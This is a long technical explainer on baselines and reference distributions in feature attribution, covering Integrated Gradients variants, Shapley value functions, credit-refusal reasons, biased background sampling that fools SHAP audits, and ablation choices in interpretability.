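Using a constant baseline of another colour only changes which pixels Integrated Gradients ignores. With a white baseline, the whale's black patches can receive attribution, but its white patches can't, because white now represents absence.

The maximum distance baseline, one of four alternatives that Sturmfels and colleagues compare, replaces each pixel with the valid value farthest from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.3 becomes 1 and a pixel at 0.8 becomes 0. No pixel can match its baseline, because the two always differ by at least 0.5. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph, in which the object may still be clearly visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it no longer represents a lack of information. It also treats similar pixels very differently, giving a pixel at 0.49 a baseline of 1 and a pixel at 0.51 a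 baseline of 0.

When the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, absence means losing fine detail, which is close to what people mean when they say they can't make something out. Blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so they score low, and the map favours edges and texture over the inside of smooth regions. A photograph that is already blurry differs very little from its baseline. Choi and colleagues tested artificially blurred photographs and found that the method failed to produce meaningful attributions.

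A uniform noise baseline represents a missing pixel with a random value, where every value is equally likely. It isn't biased towards any colour or towards edges. But in any single draw, some baseline pixels happen to be close to the image's actual values, and those pixels receive attributions near zero, which leaves speckles in the attribution map. Because each pixel is drawn independently, the baseline also looks nothing like a photograph, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

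A milder alternative to a uniform noise baseline is the photograph with Gaussian noise added, which treats information as absent when each pixel is known only approximately. If the noise is slight, the object is still visible in the baseline, so the attribution covers only what the exact pixel values add to a noisy copy. With a lot of noise, clipped to the valid range, the baseline approaches uniform noise.

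### Averaging over many baselines

The obvious remedy for accidents in a single random baseline is to draw many and average the scores. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a method of this kind, expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues developed. For a reference distribution $D$,

$$\phi_i^{EG} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

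The method estimates this average by repeatedly drawing a baseline from $D$ and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from that baseline to the input, then computing one gradient there. The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over $D$. The estimates converge more slowly than those of ordinary Integrated Gradients because the method samples baselines as well as positions.

The usual choice for $D$ is the training data. Absence then means not knowing which training image one is looking at, and each baseline is a real photograph. However, the points between two photographs are see-through blends of both, and the network's training data is unlikely to have included such images. Payne and colleagues point out that the whole data set is only one possible reference set. They restrict the sampling to a ball around the input, and the maps change noticeably with its radius. Their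 general formula averages the gradients without multiplying by $x_i - x_i'$, so a feature that equals its baseline value can still get a nonzero score, but the scores don't have to add up to a difference in output.

Averaging over baselines reduces the blindness to the baseline's colour but does not always remove it. In a linear model with weight $w_i$, expected gradients gives feature $i$ a score of $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's mean over $D$. A pixel at its average brightness therefore scores zero, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. The problem is smaller in a network with strong interactions, because the contributions from brighter and darker baselines need not cancel.

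When the baselines are the input plus Gaussian noise, the same formula gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero, because the mean of the noisy copies is the photograph itself and so $\bar{x}_i = x_i$. With a weight of 10 and a pixel at 0.6, baselines of 0.5 and 0.7 give scores of 1 and −1, which average to zero. For other models, the average scores depend on how the output curves around the photograph, plus sampling error. Sturmfels and colleagues compare this version of expected gradients with a variant of the older SmoothGrad method that multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy of the input by that copy and averages the results. They call the two methods quite similar, but for a linear model the SmoothGrad variant gives $w_i x_i$ instead of zero.

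Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by using each one to rank the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then removing the top-ranked pixels and recording how far the network's score fell. The training distribution and uniform noise beat most of the others. Blur did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, and this kind of match between baseline and removal method is a concern for all tests of this type. They conclude that no baseline is established as best. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) cite the article as a motivation for using distributions instead of single images. That is a fair account of its direction, but it omits that Sturmfels and colleagues also ask whether replacing a baseline with a distribution only postpones the problem, since the researcher must then choose the distribution.

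### Tables of data

Results on photographs don't fully carry over to tabular data. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six types of baseline with four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They used five tabular data sets, covering phone-like motion sensors, credit card fraud, crime rates in American communities, spam, and the risk of reoffending. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much worse the classifier performed. A larger drop in performance suggests that the method had found features the classifier relied on.

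No baseline was consistently best. On average, constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines did about equally well. Uniform noise and maximum distance often failed to beat a random baseline, although uniform noise had been among the better choices for photographs. On the fraud data, all the baselines performed equally well.

Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data. Their result for uniform noise fits this, since uniform noise in tabular data can combine values that no real record would contain. Their good result for Gaussian noise supports it less than they think. They explain that result by saying that many natural quantities follow a normal distribution, but they centre the Gaussian baseline on the record under study, so its values are spread around that record rather than distributed like the population.

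The set-up also limits what the comparison can show. Haug and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so an all-zero baseline set each of these features to its average. That may be why a simple constant performed reasonably well. They also describe maximum distance as the observation farthest from the current one, whereas Sturmfels and colleagues construct the farthest valid image, which need not be in any data set. The poor results for maximum distance on tables may therefore not apply to the baseline of the same name used for images. Because columns in a table have no natural neighbours, Haug and colleagues adapted blurring by shuffling the columns 1,000 times and averaging the results.

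### Baselines chosen by the model's output

Absence can also be defined by the model's output rather than by a property of the input. In this approach, we decide what the model should output when it has no information, then look for an input that produces that output.

The original condition, a baseline score near zero, is a weak test of neutrality and works badly for two-class models. If a lending model outputs the probability that an applicant will default, a score near zero is a confident prediction that she won't. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo et al., 2020) proposes, for Shapley values, a baseline that scores at the decision threshold, where the model's user could decide either way.

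Many inputs score exactly at the threshold, so Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by moving all the features together. Suppose a single-layer model's approval score rises with income and falls with debt. The search starts from the lowest income and highest debt in the data, then raises the income percentile and lowers the debt percentile by equal amounts until the score reaches 0.5. It might stop at the 60th percentile for income and the 40th for debt. If the features are continuous and the output is continuous and monotonic, such a point exists whenever the model can output 0.5.

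In deeper networks the procedure has to work backwards through the layers, and it produces a separate baseline for each neuron in the first hidden layer. This leaves no single input from which to start a straight path, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The evidence for the neutral baseline is mixed. When Izzo and colleagues retrained models after replacing the top-ranked features with averages, the neutral baseline did best on credit card default data, but baselines sampled from the data did best on synthetic data. The neutral baseline still has a clear advantage as a reference for a decision, because the attributions add up to the applicant's distance from the threshold.

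#### Unlearning

Choi and colleagues argue that black, blurred and noisy baselines all bring in assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that may not hold for the model. Their method, UNI, builds a new baseline for every image. It first copies the network and changes the copy's weights by one step in the direction that most increases the error on that image, so that the copy partly "unlearns" it. It then adjusts the image's pixels, within a fixed limit, until the original network's prediction for the adjusted image resembles the copy's prediction for the unadjusted one. The adjusted image then serves as the baseline for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

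One test of UNI measures whether confidence in the predicted class rises steadily along the path, as it should if the path leads from no evidence to full evidence. On six ImageNet classifiers, the average rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for standard Integrated Gradients. Some of this advantage is built in, because UNI searches for a nearby image with lower confidence.

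UNI's baseline may not be free of signal. It is the original photograph with a small, optimised change, and researchers make adversarial images like the disguised microscope in the same way. Choi and colleagues say that matching the unlearned network erases or covers the features the model uses, and their pictures show examples. But the limit on pixel changes leaves much of the photograph in place. Any pixel the search does not change still scores zero, so UNI replaces a bias towards bright pixels with a bias towards pixels that the optimiser found useful to change.

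#### Maximum entropy

Martino and Tschiatschek state the desired output most explicitly. Their method, FRInGe, uses as its reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which is 0.001 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This uniform distribution has the maximum entropy, or greatest uncertainty. FRInGe plots a path from the model's actual prediction to the uniform one, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and places waypoints along it. It then changes the photograph's pixels in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow the waypoints. At each step it multiplies the gradients by the changes in the pixels. It adds up these products over all the steps and reverses their signs to get the attributions.

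Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Its best results were on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match changes in the model's confidence. There it had the highest average of the eleven on five of the six networks. The results for two of them, where higher is better, were:

| Method | Size-sensitive insertion, ResNet-18 | Size-sensitive insertion, Inception-v3 | Plain insertion, ResNet-18 | Plain insertion, Inception-v3 |
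|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.761 | 0.492 | 0.709 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.443 | 0.673 | 0.415 | 0.647 |
| BlurIG | 0.577 | 0.735 | 0.563 | 0.758 |

BlurIG follows a path of progressively blurred images. It scored highest on the plain insertion test, perhaps because that test also used blurring. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored higher than BlurIG in the size-sensitive test, but the difference is within the margin of error.

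FRInGe mostly moves the choice of baseline elsewhere instead of removing it. The search may stop before the prediction is uniform, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output at the stopping point. Even a perfectly uniform prediction doesn't determine that difference, because the logits only have to be equal and could all be 0 or all be 4. For a photograph whose top logit is 12, the attributions would then add up to 12 or to 8. The method also needs a rule that favours smooth changes to the image, which reintroduces an assumption about what images look like. Without this rule, the attributions did worse on both insertion tests.

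### One prediction, four scientific questions

Scientists often have a specific comparison in mind and don't need a neutral baseline. For example, in *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small network on simulated maps of yearly surface temperature, each with 10,512 grid points. From one map, the network estimates the global mean temperature averaged over many simulations of the same year. The averaging cancels natural swings such as El Niño and leaves the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. On simulations not used in training, the network's estimates were off by 0.068°C on average.

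For one simulated map of 2022 the network's estimate was 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this single estimate with four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Total to divide | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, mostly positive |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
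| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific, mostly negative |

The map shows which regions led the network to put 2022 above the nineteenth-century level when the baseline is 1850–1880, and below the late-twenty-first-century level when it is 2070–2100. Deep SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave almost the same maps as Integrated Gradients for each baseline, so the differences between the maps come from the baselines.

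Some of the low scores are informative because the input differed from the baseline there. The simulated 2025 has a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific that sets it apart from 2022, yet the region scores close to zero. This suggests that the network has learned to disregard El Niño, as the task requires. Similarly, the high latitudes have warmed greatly since 1850–1880 but contribute almost nothing, possibly because temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide. With the all-zero baseline, a grid point at exactly 0°C would also score zero, but only because it matched the baseline.

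The all-zero baseline is the weakest of the four. No map in the data resembled a planet at 0°C everywhere, so the network is extrapolating at this baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues read the high scores in the tropics and subtropics as a sign that the network has learned how stored heat keeps the Earth above freezing. But a model that only averaged the temperatures on the map, with equal weights, would produce a similar pattern. Each point's score would be proportional to its temperature in degrees Celsius, so the tropics, being warmest, would score highest.

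Mamalakis and colleagues think classification is different because the classes already define the alternatives, so one uninformative baseline should be enough. They credit Sundararajan and colleagues with the advice that this baseline should make all classes equally likely. That advice isn't in the 2017 paper, which mentions a "neutral" prediction in passing but gives a near-zero score and an absence of signal as its conditions. The argument for a single baseline is also doubtful, because black, blurred and noisy images could all be considered uninformative, yet using them as baselines highlights different parts of the same photograph.

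A historical average can also be a poor baseline, because the average state may never have occurred. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* discusses this for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions loop chaotically around two lobes. The paper warns that a network trained on realistic states may respond oddly to an unrealistic average, and that even a line between two real states can pass through physically meaningless ones. It suggests using a reference forecast, another run from the same set of forecasts, or an average for the particular day of the year instead.

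Because the Lorenz equations are known, the researchers could also calculate a reference for each type of attribution, showing what it should look like if the network had learned the true dynamics. Methods with a user-chosen baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, and methods with a built-in one, such as gradient times input, each came close to the reference for their own type. Excluding one variant of LRP, the sizes of the scores correlated with that reference at 0.86 to 0.99. Against the reference for the other type, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Both the formulas and the baselines contribute to that gap, but a scientist who checked a correct attribution against the wrong reference would conclude that the network had learned the wrong physics.

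## Absent features in Shapley values

Integrated Gradients moves all features together from the baseline to the input. Methods based on Shapley values add features one at a time, so the researcher has to decide what the model receives in place of the features not yet added.

### From partial inputs to scores

In attribution, the features are the players in Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule, and the model's output is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With two features, the first one scores

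$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

The brackets cover the same two orders as in the product example, with feature 1 joining first and then second. Swapping the labels gives $\phi_2$. For $d$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

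The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. With three features, feature 1 comes first in two of the six orderings, so the change from adding it to the empty set has a weight of one third. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, put the limit for exact calculation at about ten features. Beyond that, most software uses a sample of subsets.

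Researchers call $v$ the value function. It equals $f(x)$ when every feature is present, but for all other subsets it depends on what replaces the absent features. Three choices are common.

Baseline Shapley takes the values of absent features from **a single baseline**, a fixed input $x'$, so $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. This is the method used earlier for the product of two features.

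**Interventional** Shapley values draw absent features from a reference distribution, regardless of the kept values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. In practice, the software pastes the kept values over each record in a set, often called the background data, then runs the model and averages the outputs. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that the resulting scores are the average, over all the records, of the Baseline Shapley scores with that record as the baseline.

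The **conditional** version averages the model's output only over cases that share the kept values, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. For a lending model, if we keep an applicant's 38 years of employment and drop her age, this version averages over the ages of people who have worked for 38 years. The interventional version would also include impossible ages, such as 20.

Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP, the method and software library that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, with conditional averages. They approximated these with interventional averages by assuming that features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if features are independent. According to *We Need Explanation Cards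 to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the interventional version is now the most common.

### Two features that always agree

The simplest case in which they disagree is a model that ignores one of its two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and take the values 1 and −1 equally often. For the input $(1, 1)$, the value functions are:

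| Features kept | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional versions differ only when $x_2$ is kept alone. The interventional version draws $x_1$ from all the data, so it averages 1 and −1 to get 0. The conditional version gets 1, because $x_1$ must be 1 when $x_2$ is. Putting these values into the two-feature formula gives interventional scores of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and conditional scores of 0.5 each.

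Averaging the scores from single baselines also gives the interventional scores. Against $(-1, -1)$ the scores are 2 and 0, and against $(1, 1)$ they are both 0, so the averages are 1 and 0.

A second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every case that can occur. Conditional scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, but interventional scores are 1 and 0 for $f$ and 0 and 1 for $g$. The two models differ only on $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which never occur. Much of the dispute between supporters of the two versions is about whether a model's behaviour on such inputs should affect the scores.

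### The case for intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should. They use the same example with values of 0 and 1, and object that the conditional version gives credit to a feature the model never reads. One of Shapley's conditions is that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The theorem applies this condition to the value function $v$, where it holds because the conditional $v$ changes when $x_2$ joins the empty set. The condition fails for the model, which is what users care about.

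Janzing and colleagues use causal inference to argue for the interventional value. They separate an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income field. Real income may be related to education, age and place of birth, but the model's output depends only on the numbers in its fields. To find the effect of one field, we should therefore set it to a chosen value and leave the others with their usual distribution. The model's average output under this intervention is the interventional value. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how the real-world quantities affect one another.

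Merrick and Taly give an example in which conditional scores could mislead someone checking for discrimination. A removals company's model recommends every man and no women, regardless of whether they can lift heavy objects. In the data, 90 per cent of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the interventional scores are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting. The conditional scores are 0.05 each, which suggests that the model relies on lifting as much as on sex.

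Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If every applicant has a different income to the penny, only one record in the data matches any given income. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, whatever the model does, all of an input's features get equal scores if we average over exact matches and none of the input's values appear elsewhere in the data. Keeping any single feature then leaves only the input itself to average over, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets the whole difference in output, and each feature comes first equally often. In a diabetes data set with 442 patients, adding a tiny amount of noise gave all the features identical scores. Averaging over near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

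Researchers usually fit a second model to estimate the conditional distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Aas and colleagues developed such methods for SHAP. The conditional scores depend on this estimate as well as on the model under study, so calling the baseline "conditional" doesn't fully specify it.

### The case for staying near real data

Interventional values often rely on off-distribution inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 38 years of employment. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem.

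Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew the right explanation. Each normal record had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1 per cent of the records, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the five largest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do so with very little noise, and two thirds failed with the most noise. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate, although they had the advantage of using the exact distribution of the data rather than an estimate.

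Their second argument also concerns discrimination but supports the opposite conclusion to Merrick and Taly's. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 per cent of the data. Its average interventional score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores stayed close to the original's.

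Both examples are sound, because "does the model discriminate?" can refer to direct use of the sex field or to indirect use through other fields. Interventional scores measure direct use. The penalised network had largely stopped using the sex field, so a score of zero is fair. But its predictions had hardly changed, apparently because it could recover the same information from other fields. Conditional scores reflect this indirect use but can't distinguish it from direct use, as the removals example shows. An auditor concerned about both kinds of use therefore needs both scores.

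Aas and colleagues go further, saying that ignoring dependence between features can make explanations "very wrong", even for a simple linear model. In their experiments, their method comes closer to the true Shapley values than SHAP's usual approximation does. But they define the true values with conditional averages, so the experiments can't show that conditional averages were the right target. For $f = x_1$, the scores 1 and 0 would count as an error by their standard.

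### The model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the world that produced the data, and support each recommendation with an experiment.

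For the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers on the lending site LendingClub would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then reset the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score, like the expected gradients score, is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. Resetting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount, so no other ranking could have lowered the predicted risk faster. The experiment illustrates what the score measures, but it isn't independent evidence that the score serves applicants better.

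The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to put weight on only one of several correlated features. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because a gene the lasso had left out could still get credit through its correlation with one it had included. But interventional scores did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

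Because conditional scores can give credit to features the model doesn't use, they also depend on which unused features the researcher includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a conditional score and the other scores shrank.

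A third position uses the causal relations between the real features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes counting a feature's total effect, including its effect on other features. Suppose that $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the earlier example. Setting $x_2$ to 1 then also makes $x_1$ equal to 1, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the scores are 1 and 0. This method answers a question many users have, such as how a person's prediction would change if she got a degree. But it needs a causal map of the features, which researchers seldom have.

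*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function. Chen and colleagues' rule is still the most useful starting point, as long as "true to the model" includes the model's behaviour on inputs it may never receive.

### Compared with whom?

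Choosing the interventional version still leaves open which people the reference distribution should include. Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting debt from income, both in thousands. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 30. The bank requires 40, so it refuses her. The linear formula gives her attributions against three groups:

| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt |
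|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 25 | 15 | +10 | +5 |
| Approved applicants | 70 | 15 | 55 | −20 | −5 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 53 | 12 | 41 | −3 | −8 |

Compared with all applicants, her income and debt both count in her favour, which is true but doesn't explain the refusal. Compared with approved applicants, both count against her, and income is the larger problem. Compared with applicants who only just passed, debt is the larger problem. The model, the applicant and the value function are the same in each row.

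Merrick and Taly found a milder version of this in a model of LendingClub loans with five features. They studied a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28, under a rule that accepted 15 per cent of applications:

| Reference group | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
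| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The number of recently opened accounts is the main reason in both rows. But comparing her with all applicants makes her debt ratio, credit score and income appear to have played no part, although all three separate her from people the lender accepted. Merrick and Taly conclude that the person asking for the explanation should choose the reference group deliberately. If a student wants to know why an essay got a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

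### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face this choice when they refuse credit, because the law requires them to send the applicant a notice stating their principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, gives two example methods for identifying those reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, but one uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. In the bank example, the first method would select debt, while the second would show no shortfall because the applicant is better than the overall average on both factors.

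The commentary also requires the reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". This favours interventional or single-baseline scores, because a conditional score could lead a lender to name a factor that its model never used.

Lenders and researchers have used several reference groups. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes explanations that compare the applicant with the average person who received credit or with the general population. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses Baseline Shapley with a reference point that the lender would have accepted. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the applicant with real people whose scores fall in a passing band. It tries two ways of selecting them and notes that neither follows from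 the Shapley rule.

That paper also switches groups of related features together, which avoids some of the impossible combinations that Frye and colleagues object to. With six groups, each comparison takes only 64 runs of the model. However, grouping makes the reasons vaguer. A high score for the credit card group could mean that the applicant has a large balance, a low limit or a high ratio between them, and the notice has to specify which.

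### Averages and samples

Opposite effects can cancel out in Shapley averages too. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bike rentals in a particular hour. The hour of day had an average score of 3, against 47 for temperature. Yet when the prediction was compared with one record at a time, the hour had the largest score in absolute value in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons.

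Software usually estimates the average from a small sample, which adds random error. Two of the SHAP library's explainers select 100 records at random when the background data contain more than that (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022, *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*). In the bike example, using 100 records gave the hour a score of −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval shrank to a range from 0 to 5.1.

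*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tested this instability by redrawing the background data ten times for time-series models. KernelSHAP, the library's general-purpose method, was the most sensitive of the methods compared, but the study used only one test case per data set, so the ranking is weak evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared four ways of selecting 100 records. It warns against attributing all the variation between runs to the background sample, because KernelSHAP also samples subsets of features, and users could not hold that second source of randomness fixed in the study's setting.

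Choosing background records that resemble the case under study can make scores more stable. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) tested this on models that flag unusual electricity use. At a medical clinic, the variability of KernelSHAP's scores across the flagged cases fell by 35.7 per cent, but at a retail store only one of the methods improved significantly. Choosing similar records also changes what the scores mean, because they now explain why an hour was unusual compared with similar hours rather than with the whole year.

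### Hiding a sensitive feature

Because Shapley values depend on the background sample, someone who controls the sample can influence them. Laberge and colleagues studied a company that has to convince an auditor its model doesn't rely on a sensitive feature such as sex. The auditor knows the model's output for every person in the company's data and has found that the outputs are lower for women on average. To find out whether the model uses sex directly or other features explain the gap, she computes interventional Shapley values for women with men as the reference group. These values add up to the gap between the two averages. For privacy reasons, the company gives her only a sample of each group's records.

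The company provides an unbiased sample of women and a biased sample of men. For each man, it first calculates how much of the gap sex would account for if he were the comparison. It then gives more weight to men whose comparisons make sex look unimportant, with a penalty for changing the distribution of the model's outputs. Finally, it draws samples with these weights, runs the auditor's tests on them, and keeps the most favourable weights whose samples would rarely fail the tests.

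Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 records. The models were neural networks and two kinds of tree ensemble, trained on four data sets:

| Data set | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its attribution |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing (bank deposits) | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income | Sex | About 50% |
| Communities (violent crime) | Share of white residents | About 50% |

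In one example from Adult Income, sex fell from the most negative feature to sixth place. Since the company keeps the distribution of outputs nearly the same, the gap hardly changes, and more of it is attributed to other features. The scores are correct for the 200 men in the sample, but the company is lying when it presents those men as typical of the men in its data.

Laberge and colleagues tested a defence that used two standard statistical tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wald, to check whether the outputs for the supplied records look like a random draw from all the outputs. On honest samples, the tests worked as designed and raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases. They consistently failed to detect the attack, although they had detected an earlier one that used a genetic algorithm to alter the data. The company had optimised its attack against these tests, which makes the failure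 less surprising. The result shows that checking outputs is not enough, but it does not show whether an auditor who could also compare the men's jobs, ages and education with the full data would notice the bias.

Laberge and colleagues concentrated on one sensitive feature at a time and considered only interventional scores. Their attack also depends on interactions between features. In a model that adds up its features' separate effects, changing a man's recorded sex to female changes the output by the same amount whatever his other characteristics are, so sex gets the same score whichever men the company chooses.

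An auditor could also make the attack harder by choosing the records herself. She already has the list of outputs, so she could pick 200 at random, ask for the matching records and run the model on them to confirm the outputs. To cheat, the company would have to find or invent a different person with exactly the same score.

*RelShap* (2026) partly answers Laberge and colleagues. It argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as their distribution matches that of the training data, and that problems come from manipulated or heavily skewed samples. This reassures an honest researcher choosing between, say, the training set and the full data set. It helps an auditor less, because the biased samples of men matched the full data on the one property she could check.

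A company can still manipulate the explanation even if the background sample is drawn honestly. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) uses a similar audit but lets the company decide how to encode the data before training, for example by merging racial categories into one group versus the rest. That choice alone can lower race's rank among the features, so the auditor needs to know how the company prepared its data as well as where the background records came from.

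## What to put in place of an ablated component

Ablating a component raises the same problem as removing a feature to compute Shapley values, because the rest of the model still needs a value in its place. Let $h(x)$ be the component's activation on the input $x$, and $f(x, a)$ the model's output on $x$ when that activation is set to $a$. Zero, mean and resample ablation are the older ways to choose $a$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) added a fourth, called optimal ablation.

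| Ablation | Replacement for $h(x)$ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The component's whole output | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[h(X')]$ | All variation between inputs | The average |
| Resample | $h(X')$, for an $X'$ drawn from $D$ independently of $x$ | The link between the activation and the current input | The values the component normally takes, at their usual frequencies |
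| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,L\big(f(X, a), f(X)\big)$ | All variation between inputs | A constant, chosen to do the least damage |

$D$ is the reference distribution, usually the prompts of the task under study, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. Researchers treat the average of $L$ over $D$, called the loss gap, as the component's importance.

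In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) write the activation as $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, an average plus an input-dependent deviation. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The average contains no information about the current prompt, but removing it can still do a lot of damage if later layers rely on it.

### A component that outputs 5 or 7

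Suppose a component outputs 5 on half of all inputs and 7 on the other half, and $L$ is the squared difference between the two outputs.

In the first model, the output is the component's value. Zero ablation is off by 5 or by 7, so its average loss is $(25 + 49)/2 = 37$. Mean ablation always puts in 6 and is off by 1, for a loss of 1. Resample ablation draws the right value half the time and is off by 2 the other half, so its average loss is $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$. No constant does better than 6, so optimal ablation also has a loss of 1. Removing the average accounts for 36 ($6^2$) of zero ablation's loss of 37, and removing the variation accounts for the other 1.

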